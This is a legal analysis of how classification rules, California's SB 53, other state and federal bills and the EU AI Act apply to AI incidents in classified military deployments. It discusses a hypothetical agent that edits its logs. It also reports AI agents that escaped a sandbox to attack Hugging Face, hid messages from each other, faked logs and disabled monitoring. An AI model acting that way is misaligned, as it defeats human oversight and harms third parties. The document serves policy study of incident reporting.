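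The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures that improve safety. An engineer who emailed the raw logs to a colleague at headquarters so the company could fix the model would be taking a serious legal risk.

### Ten facts about incident B

How these rules apply in a particular case depends on the classification guide and the contract, neither of which outsiders can read. The table below assumes a typical guide for a Secret programme, a DD Form 254 and the standard disclosure clause. "Restricted" means the fact is unclassified but the developer needs approval under the contract to disclose it. "Free" means the developer can disclose the fact without approval.

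| Fact | Likely status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Restricted; classified if the guide protects the system's configuration | Contracting officer, or the authority behind the guide |
| Date of the incident | Restricted; classified if it points to an operation | Contracting officer, or the authority behind the guide |
| Agency using the model | Free if officials have announced it; a particular unit may be classified | The agency, through its earlier announcements and the guide |
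| The agent's mission | Classified | Original classification authority |
| The prompt | Classified if it contains or reveals secrets, as most working prompts probably would | Derivative classifier at first; the agency if there is doubt |
| Log extract | Classified until someone reviews it; parts may then be only restricted | Agency reviewer |
| Underlying weakness, as found in the military system | Probably classified as a vulnerability | Original classification authority |
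| Whether the weakness recurs on the commercial model | Probably free if the developer finds out by its own tests | The developer, at its own risk |
| The fix | Free as a general change to training; restricted or classified as a change to the military system | The developer for its own products; the agency for its system |
| That an incident occurred | At least restricted; classified while it would reveal a weakness an enemy could use | Contracting officer and original classification authority |

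The last row may surprise people who work on civilian incident reporting, where the existence of a failure is usually the least sensitive thing about it. An adversary who knows that a military system failed can use that knowledge to look for weaknesses. The executive order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has particular records if their existence is classified. If a newspaper reported incident B, the developer's cleared staff would still have to keep quiet about it, because a leak doesn't declassify information.

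But the table leaves some room for secrecy to shrink over time. Once the agency has replaced the model, disclosing that the old version edited its logs would do less damage. An official could reasonably classify the fact in March and release it in September. The order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards, but somebody has to notice, and busy officials have little reason to look.

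An engineer would most want the prompt and the logs, but these are the facts they are least likely to get. The exact sequence of commands matters for diagnosis, and a reviewer could in principle remove the file names, the unit and the task from it. Whether the remaining sequence would be useful depends on why the agent edited the logs. If an instruction in the Secret task confused the agent, removing the task also removes the explanation.

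### A flaw the developer finds for itself

The most important row covers a flaw that recurs in the commercial model, because millions of people may use that model. Suppose that, after incident B, the developer gives its commercial model a simulated job on its own servers, and the model edits the logs there too. Can the developer publish the result?

The argument that it can is fairly strong. The executive order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The company ran this test with its own money, on its own model, with invented logs. Part 117 sets two conditions for classifying information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. The information must incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access, and it must be at least partly owned or controlled by the government, or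 produced by or for it. If the company knew nothing of incident B, its test results would meet neither condition, even if the agency had already classified the same flaw in its own system.

The question is harder when the company knows about the classified incident. If the cleared engineer suggests that the laboratory test whether agents edit their logs, the suggestion might itself reveal a classified vulnerability. The government could then argue that the test result incorporates a secret, which is where to look. Even if that were true, the government would also need some claim to the information, and buying access to a product doesn't obviously give it a claim to everything the seller later learns about the civilian version.

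The government would have a stronger claim if the developer reproduced the flaw on a model made for the government, such as Claude Gov, than on the one it sells to the public. The developer might have produced the government model, or the test results, "for" the government in the relevant sense. The choice of weights therefore matters even if the two models behave identically.

Another passage in Part 117 supports the government's position. It says that if information a contractor develops "was previously identified as classified", the contractor must treat it as the guide directs. Read alone, this could cover any flaw that an agency has already classified, however the company found it. A narrower reading is more plausible, because the broad one would leave the two conditions with little effect. Still, a company whose guide has an entry for log tampering would take a serious risk if it relied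 on the narrower reading to publish.

If the guide doesn't cover the flaw but the company believes its finding may need classification, it must protect the finding as if it were classified and submit it to the interested agency. The duty therefore depends on what the company honestly believes. A developer that concludes that a fault in its public product is simply its own information has no duty under this provision to ask, while a more nervous developer may end up temporarily treating its own research as secret.

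The Espionage Act, a criminal statute, protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not anyone has classified it, but courts have limited what that phrase covers. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft production, because he had compiled them from lawful sources that the government had not tried to keep secret. Information about a flaw that any subscriber can trigger looks similar, but not if it reveals that the flaw also exists on a Secret network, which no subscriber could discover.

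The contract clause is also open to interpretation. The sensible reading is that it covers what the company learned by doing the contract work. A flaw in a model could "pertain" to a contract that supplies the same model, but that broader reading would also cover the safety test results that developers routinely publish when they release a new model, and there is no sign that the department expects to approve those. If an outside researcher publishes the flaw first, the exception for public information should apply under either reading.

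Two kinds of finding need more caution. The Atomic Energy Act can restrict some nuclear information even when a private person generates it, so a company that discovers its model can supply weapons-design details can't assume it may publish the result. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, so the government's score for a commercial model may be secret. Results from the developer's own tests of that model should still belong to the developer if those tests use nothing from the classified ones.

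A developer can probably disclose a flaw that it reproduces on its public model, provided that it doesn't mention the classified deployment and didn't use classified information to find the flaw. No court appears to have decided the point for an AI model. The company could improve its position by routinely testing every new model for log tampering, so that it wouldn't need a tip from the engineer. Keeping dated records of who ran the tests and why would let it prove that it hadn't received one.

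The department may have a good reason to object even when it has no power to forbid publication. Foreign intelligence services know that military models are closely related to commercial ones, and they would learn what to try from a paper about log editing. Researchers who find a security hole in software commonly give the company time to repair it before publishing the details, and a developer could agree to a similar delay. But a developer in Anthropic's position would have to train a replacement model first, so the delay might last months, during which civilian users would know nothing about the flaw.

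### Colleagues, competitors and Congress

Under the eCFR rules, a contractor may disclose classified information to its cleared employees who need it to carry out the classified contract, so even the chief executive may have no right to see the Secret logs. Companies in the program must clear a senior manager and a security officer, but they can formally exclude other executives and directors from access. The people who decide whether to withdraw a civilian product may therefore lack the most relevant evidence. If a subsidiary does the classified work, the parent company needs its own eligibility before it can receive the information.

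Uncleared executives can hear the unclassified facts, because the defence clause restricts release only outside the contractor's organisation. A contractor may disclose classified information to foreign persons, including its own employees, only if the contract specifies it and the responsible agency authorises it in writing. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the engineer may be forbidden to consult the colleague who best understands log tampering.

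A contractor can't give classified information to an attorney hired solely to represent it in a court case unless the responsible agency specifically authorises the disclosure, and it can't give such information to a court on its own initiative. A developer sued for failing to report an incident could therefore be unable to tell its own defence lawyers what happened.

Another developer might badly need a warning if its agents share the weakness. A contractor can pass classified information to another contractor to further a contract or another purpose of the contracting agency, so two companies working on the same military system may be able to discuss the weakness. General concern for AI safety does not clearly qualify as such a purpose. Even an unclassified warning needs the contracting officer's approval if it pertains to the contract. The company could much more easily share what it found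 on its public model.

A contractor may not share one agency's classified information with another agency unless the first agency authorises it. So the developer can't show the Secret logs to AI experts in the Commerce Department just because they have clearances, although the Department of Defense could arrange for them to see the logs.

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, without going through the ordinary clearance process, while their staff need clearances. But Part 117 gives contractors no general permission to brief them, and a company would normally need the department's authorisation to give a committee details of incident B. A cleared employee who suspects wrongdoing can take classified details to an inspector general and, in some cases, through that office to the intelligence committees, if they follow the secure procedures for doing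 so.

The executive order allows a federal agency to share classified information with a "U.S. entity", which includes state governments and, specifically, state emergency management bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects that state's AI incident reports, fits this definition. State recipients would still need clearances, nondisclosure agreements and a need to know. The order defines need to know by reference to "a lawful and authorized governmental function" and doesn't require that function to be federal, so an official who receives AI incident reports under a state statute could at least argue that they meet this requirement.

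However, the federal executive branch, not the developer, decides whether to accept that argument. In an emergency, an agency head can also authorise disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible, but only when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Incident B harmed no one, so disclosing it under this exception would be difficult to justify.

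## Do US civilian reporting laws reach classified systems?

If the Department of Defense barred a developer from reporting incident B to California, the company's lawyers would ask whether state law required the report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has no exception for classified networks. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, whoever runs them. But the act defines these incidents so narrowly that it would not cover most failures on a classified network, even if nothing about them were secret.

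### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Theft or tampering: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
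- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definitions of catastrophic harm and deception depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

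- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control has a much lower threshold, because one injured person is enough, but the act does not define the term. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's John Lindsay told a California Assembly hearing in August 2026 that the company considers factors such as whether a model is pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. If the first factor carried much weight, an agent that pursued its assigned objective by forbidden means might not count as out of control.

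The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must within 24 hours tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The 24-hour rule may suit classified incidents better, because the authority doesn't have to be a state agency. A cleared FBI agent or the department's criminal investigators might qualify. It is unclear whether telling them would replace the 15-day report, so a careful company would assume it must file both.

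The reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to name the customer, the network or the mission, or supply the prompt. It can file a report with little detail first and amend it later. For incident B, a two-sentence report might contain nothing classified, although the defence contract could still require approval for it.

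A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

### Confidential reports and secret facts

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to national security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incident information that leaves out anything that would compromise national security.

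None of this makes it legal to send classified information to Cal OES. The exemption stops a journalist from demanding the report, but federal secrecy law also restricts what the official who opens it may read. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure web portal, which they can reach by scanning a QR code. A contractor cannot put classified information into an ordinary web portal, even one that the state protects well.

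State officials may lack clearances, though this is probably not the hardest obstacle. The cybersecurity centre that runs the portal works with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and intelligence-sharing centres around the country. Since 2010 a federal programme has given some state and local officials clearances for such work, so Cal OES is more likely than most state offices to have cleared staff. But SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to have cleared staff, and the developer would still need federal permission to brief them.

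SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law, but only in documents they publish under the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The next part, which covers incident reports, has no redaction clause. The Legislature may have thought redactions were unnecessary in a confidential report that requires so little information. A developer can achieve much the same effect by writing a short description, but must be careful about what it leaves out, because the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect a company that omits a detail because federal law requires it to.

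### Lawful activity of the federal government

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", but it is unclear how much this exclusion covers. A broad reading would exclude any risk that arises while an agency is lawfully using a model. Hardly any event in a classified deployment could then count as catastrophic harm or deception, since both definitions depend on catastrophic risk.

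A narrower reading covers only the risks of what the government decides to do, such as bombing a weapons factory with a model's help. It would not cover the risk from an agent on the same network that started attacking civilian computers against its operators' wishes, because that risk would come from the agent's behaviour rather than the agency's decisions. The narrow reading is more plausible, partly because the act directs courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes, which include alerting public authorities to emerging dangers. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

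The word "lawful" is also hard for a developer to apply. Whether a strike that killed civilians was lawful can depend on whether the commander made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious warning. The developer would need to know what the commander knew, and that information is likely to be in a classified investigation file.

The exclusion does not affect theft or loss of control, because neither definition mentions catastrophic risk. If an agent on a Secret network ignored a command to stop and its actions injured one technician, the developer would have an incident to report even if the agency had acted lawfully. The same would be true if thieves stole the model's weights and used them in a way that hurt somebody, but theft alone is not reportable.

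### Contracts that conflict with the act

Under Section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The standard defence clause allows disclosures that the contracting officer has approved. A developer that asked for approval and was refused therefore has a strong claim to the exception, because it can't obey both the contract and the state. A developer that never asked has a weaker claim, since the officer might have agreed.

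Developers have little time to ask for permission before California's reporting deadline. The clause requires ten business days' notice, which is usually about two weeks and takes up nearly all of California's 15 days. A company that spent its first two days working out what had happened would be too late to give full notice and still report on time. A developer could also reach the fifteenth day with neither permission nor a refusal, and would then have to argue that silence creates a strict conflict.

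The words "to the extent" also mean that the developer must still report whatever it is allowed to disclose. For example, if the contract forbids it to reveal the mission but the officer approves a sentence about altered logs, the developer has to report that sentence.

Section 5(d) may not cover a developer whose contract runs through an integrator. Suppose Palantir has the contract with the department and the developer has one only with Palantir. The developer may have accepted the same secrecy terms, but read literally, the exception doesn't apply because no federal entity is a party to the developer's contract. There is a similar gap if the developer's subsidiary signs the contract, because section 5(d) doesn't mention affiliates, although the act defines the word. It would be odd for a company to have a stronger duty to disclose because it was further removed from the military customer,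 and a court might avoid that result. But the instruction to construe the act liberally would weigh against reading an exception broadly.

A developer in this position may have a way around the gap if it holds its own facility clearance. A company with that clearance normally signs a security agreement directly with the government, on DD Form 441, promising to follow the rules for classified contractors. That agreement might count as a contract between a federal entity and the developer. It would help only with classified facts, because the restrictions on unclassified information come from the procurement contract.

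The act's whistle-blower provisions are less likely to conflict with a defence contract. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from telling "a federal authority" about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. An inspector general is a federal authority and can receive classified information. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer in incident B might not qualify unless safety was part of the job. State law also protects employees only against the developer, so it would not help one who faced federal prosecution for disclosing secrets to the wrong person.

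### When federal law overrides the state

Even without section 5(d), California could not force a developer to hand over classified facts. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law preempts a state law when a company can't comply with both, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. SB 53 acknowledges this in section 5(e). A developer charged under the Espionage Act therefore could not use a state reporting deadline as a defence.

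Preemption is less certain for facts that are unclassified but restricted by contract. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped California from applying its minimum milk prices to certain military purchases, because federal procurement rules required competition on price. A developer could argue by analogy that the federal disclosure clause overrides a state reporting duty. The state could reply that the clause allows approved disclosures, so the two rules conflict only when an officer refuses approval.

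A separate doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, prevents states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or the companies it deals with. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out federal contractors at a nuclear site. SB 53 applies to frontier developers whether or not they work for the government, so it does not single out contractors. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court upheld a state rule requiring suppliers to report the liquor they shipped to military bases. Immunity therefore probably does not excuse a developer from reporting an unclassified incident just because its customer is the military. But California could not order the Department of Defense to file a report.

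### Incidents A, B and C under California law

The table shows how the three invented incidents compare with the four definitions, leaving secrecy aside.

| Kind | A: fabricated detail | B: altered logs | C: forbidden surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | No; nobody touched the weights | No; nobody touched the weights | No; an authorised user ran the model normally |
| Catastrophic harm | Almost certainly not | No; no harm occurred | No; no deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale |
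| Loss of control | Probably not; the model did its task badly | No; nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception | No | Possibly, if the developer does the monitoring | No; any deception was the user's |

Incident A has the worst consequences, but the developer would almost certainly have no duty to report it, even if the strike killed more than 50 people. The definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of three things, and it did none of them. It did not help with any of the listed weapons or evade anyone's control, and a human decided to strike. Even if an officer who approves a target without checking it provides no meaningful oversight, as a critic could argue, the law would also require conduct that would be a crime such as murder or assault if a human did it. An analyst who included a false detail by mistake would not usually be guilty of either.

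The outcome would be the same without secrecy. If a model in a civilian hospital invented a test result and a doctor relied on it, the developer wouldn't have to report that either. The answer might change for A if the software had selected and attacked the target with no human involved, although the exclusion for lawful federal activity would then matter.

Whether Incident B is reportable depends on whose logs the agent altered. The deception must be "against the frontier developer" and must subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. The omission of users looks deliberate, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to evading the control of the "developer or user". If the department or an integrator monitors the agent, deceiving them does not count under this provision. If the developer runs its own safeguards, as OpenAI says it does for the department, the same behaviour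 could be reportable. A developer that gives up monitoring therefore has fewer legal duties, and it also knows less about what its agent does.

Even with developer-run monitoring, the company would have to decide whether B "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It could point out that the agent was only sorting maintenance requests and hurt nobody. A safety researcher might reply that an agent willing to hide its actions from monitors is much more dangerous when it gets a more important job. The act doesn't provide a test for choosing between these arguments.

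Incident C is the clearest example of an incident that SB 53 does not cover, because the law is not about surveillance and C matches none of its four definitions. C may breach the contract and federal surveillance law, so the exclusion for lawful activity might not apply, but C would still not meet any of the definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's SB 53 as enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define "critical safety incident" identically. A and C should therefore fall outside all three laws, while B's status remains arguable.

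New York had considered a wider reporting duty. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that in September 2025 the state's bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request and the theft or "escape" of a model. A spokesperson for the bill's Senate author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Incident B might well have qualified under that wording, regardless of whose monitoring the agent had subverted.

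New York is stricter about timing. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the defence clause requires ten business days' notice, a contractor with a reportable incident could hardly avoid either missing the state's deadline or breaching the clause.

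Laws that define critical safety incidents the same way may still have different exceptions, so a developer would have to check each one for an equivalent of section 5(d) and for an exclusion of lawful federal activity. If a state had no contract exception, the developer would have to rely on preemption, which is a strong defence for classified facts but a more doubtful one for unclassified facts that its contract restricts.

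### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an incident on unclassified systems tested the definitions. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

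OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, among other methods. They were apparently looking for information to help them do well on the test. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

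This seems like the kind of event that a law on critical AI incidents should cover. But nobody died or was physically injured, and there was no billion-dollar loss, so only the deception provision could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They thought that the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but the public evidence at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought that the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. This is more convincing than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The hardest element to establish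 was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury.

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much more like deception than what was known in July. The findings don't establish how much catastrophic risk the incident demonstrated, but hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised cyberattack seems at least relevant to a definition that lists cyberattacks without human oversight.

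Cal OES concluded that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters. Snow did not explain which element was missing. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the act.

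Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the act requires developers to reach conclusions before they report, although reporting is meant to gather the information needed to reach them. A company may need weeks to determine whether an agent was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena would rather require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if no harm results. They also point out that a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a summary, far less than OpenAI eventually published.

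Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that, in response to OpenAI's disclosure, the company had searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. A vendor running the tests had left an internet connection open. Anthropic might have found these cases without OpenAI's disclosure.

A similar breach inside a classified network would probably not have this effect. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. On an isolated network, the victim would be another government system, whose administrators could not publish a blog post about the attack. Snow acknowledged that California knew about the summer's incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, not because the law required it. Secrecy rules out such voluntary disclosure, and the legal duty to report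 is too narrow to replace it.

A more recent OpenAI disclosure is closer to incident B. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The monitoring belonged to the developer, so the main obstacle to treating B as deception is absent here. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES.

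### California after the breach

In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to develop new AI safety recommendations. After an oversight hearing on 27 October, lawmakers promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). None of these steps has changed the four definitions.

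The state has meanwhile used other laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither allegation depends on a missed incident report. In principle, similar claims could follow a failure in a classified deployment, but Bonta had an unusually detailed public record to draw on.

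It is still unclear whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report in California. At the August hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the portal. Snow answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but did not identify a report. The state's page for *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none filed yet. A summary showing no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definitions missed what did, or that developers failed to report. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even a complete summary would be hard to interpret for classified systems, because Cal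 OES must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

### Federal proposals for civilian reporting

A federal agency would be a more practical recipient for a classified report than Cal OES because it has cleared staff and secure networks. Congress has considered having the Department of Commerce receive incident reports. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026 by two House members from opposing parties, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require developers to report critical safety incidents there. Later that month, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower AI Incident Reporting Act, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

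Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report an incident after discovering it, and Commerce would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control, as well as unauthorised access to weights. On that description, incident B would be reportable even if the department did all the monitoring, because the operator doesn't have to be the developer. Theft of weights would be reportable before anyone was hurt. Incidents A and C would probably still be excluded, A because an ordinary factual error doesn't undermine anyone's control.

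Secrecy would still be a problem if the report went to Commerce, unless Congress expressly provided for contractors to report classified incidents there or the Department of Defense agreed to the reports.

The Senate has its own incident bill, S. 5061, which would "improve the tracking and processing" of AI security and safety incidents. A senator introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). Its title matches that of a 2024 bill from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, which proposed a database for voluntary reports. If S. 5061 revives that plan, it would give developers somewhere to send a report without obliging them to do so. Bills that have not become law by the end of this Congress in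 early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. (The defence bills, which would create reporting duties inside the military, are separate.)

Reporting under a federal system could also satisfy California's requirements. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, if the document is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard, and does so, complies with California's incident-reporting rules without having to send the state a report. This is probably the neatest legal solution for classified incidents, because the developer could report only to cleared federal officials, but it requires a suitable federal standard.

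The White House's voluntary framework for advanced models does not appear to provide an incident reporting standard equivalent to California's. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The administration showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some companies expected to follow it are working from memory. The text could still contain a confidential reporting process, which would be more useful for classified deployments than a public one. Cal OES would need to see the text to decide whether the federal standard is equivalent to its own.

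## Do European and British rules reach classified systems?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a single death can make an incident reportable, even if the model only made a mistake. Incident A therefore fits the EU's definition much better than California's. But the Act excludes military and national security work. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers only the military's AI system or also the general-purpose model inside it, which the developer may also be selling to civilians in the EU.

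### Systems used "exclusively" for defence

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also says that the Act does not affect member states' competence over national security, whatever kind of entity does the work for them. The article appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, which includes this July's amendments.

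Despite the word "exclusively", military use of a system remains excluded even if the system also has civilian customers, according to *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act. If a company sells the same translation system to a defence ministry and to hospitals, the company must comply with the Act because one of the system's purposes is civilian, but the ministry's own use is excluded. If the company had sold the system only to hospitals and an army later adopted it, the army's use would be excluded too. But if the police borrow a military system for law enforcement, the Act applies and the police must make sure that the system complies.

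The exclusion thus depends on what people use the system for, and it would cover almost any use on a classified military network. Whether it covers intelligence work is less certain. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it does not, and that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain made telecoms companies hand over data to its intelligence agencies. A court that took the same approach might treat a developer's duties separately from its customer's military activities.

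### The model inside the system

Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

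A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose the model in incident A is also sold in the EU. Three points support the argument that its developer must report the incident. First, Article 2's exclusion for exclusively military use mentions only AI systems, while its exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release mention "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers evidently knew how to exempt a model and did not do so for defence. Second, the definition of a serious incident refers to the death of "a person", with no geographical limit. Third, reporting still serves a purpose when the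 incident is military, because a fault in a general-purpose model can recur in every product built on it.

The developer's lawyers could use the same definition to argue the opposite. A serious incident has to involve an AI *system*, and the Act "does not apply" to the system that failed. They could add that the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the Union market, which a failure on an American military network may not have.

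The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because a military chatbot still meets the Act's definition of an AI system even if the Act imposes no duties on the military that uses it. The text therefore slightly supports a duty to report for an American deployment. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

For a European military system, the developer probably has no such duty. Making a contractor tell the AI Office how a French targeting system failed would affect France's competence over national security, which Article 2(3) protects "in any event". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Neither provision protects the United States, or Britain since it left the EU, so the Act may protect French military secrets from the AI Office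 better than American ones.

A developer has a better argument against reporting if the military uses a separate version not sold in the EU, such as Claude Gov. But under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider's later development of a model normally counts as part of that model's lifecycle. If Claude Gov and a commercial Claude came from the same initial training run, the AI Office could treat them as one model.

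### Deadlines and confidentiality

The Act does not set a deadline in days for reports under Article 55. The deadlines are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. They are counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

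| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. This is far more than California requires. It would be hard to describe the chain of events behind a military strike in an unclassified report.

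The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them. A developer that read in a newspaper that its model was involved in incident A would therefore have to follow up, even if the department had told it nothing.

The code's initial signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection, which also have agreements with the Department of Defense, were not on the initial list. A company that provides a model with systemic risk has the duties in Article 55 even if it has not signed the code, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

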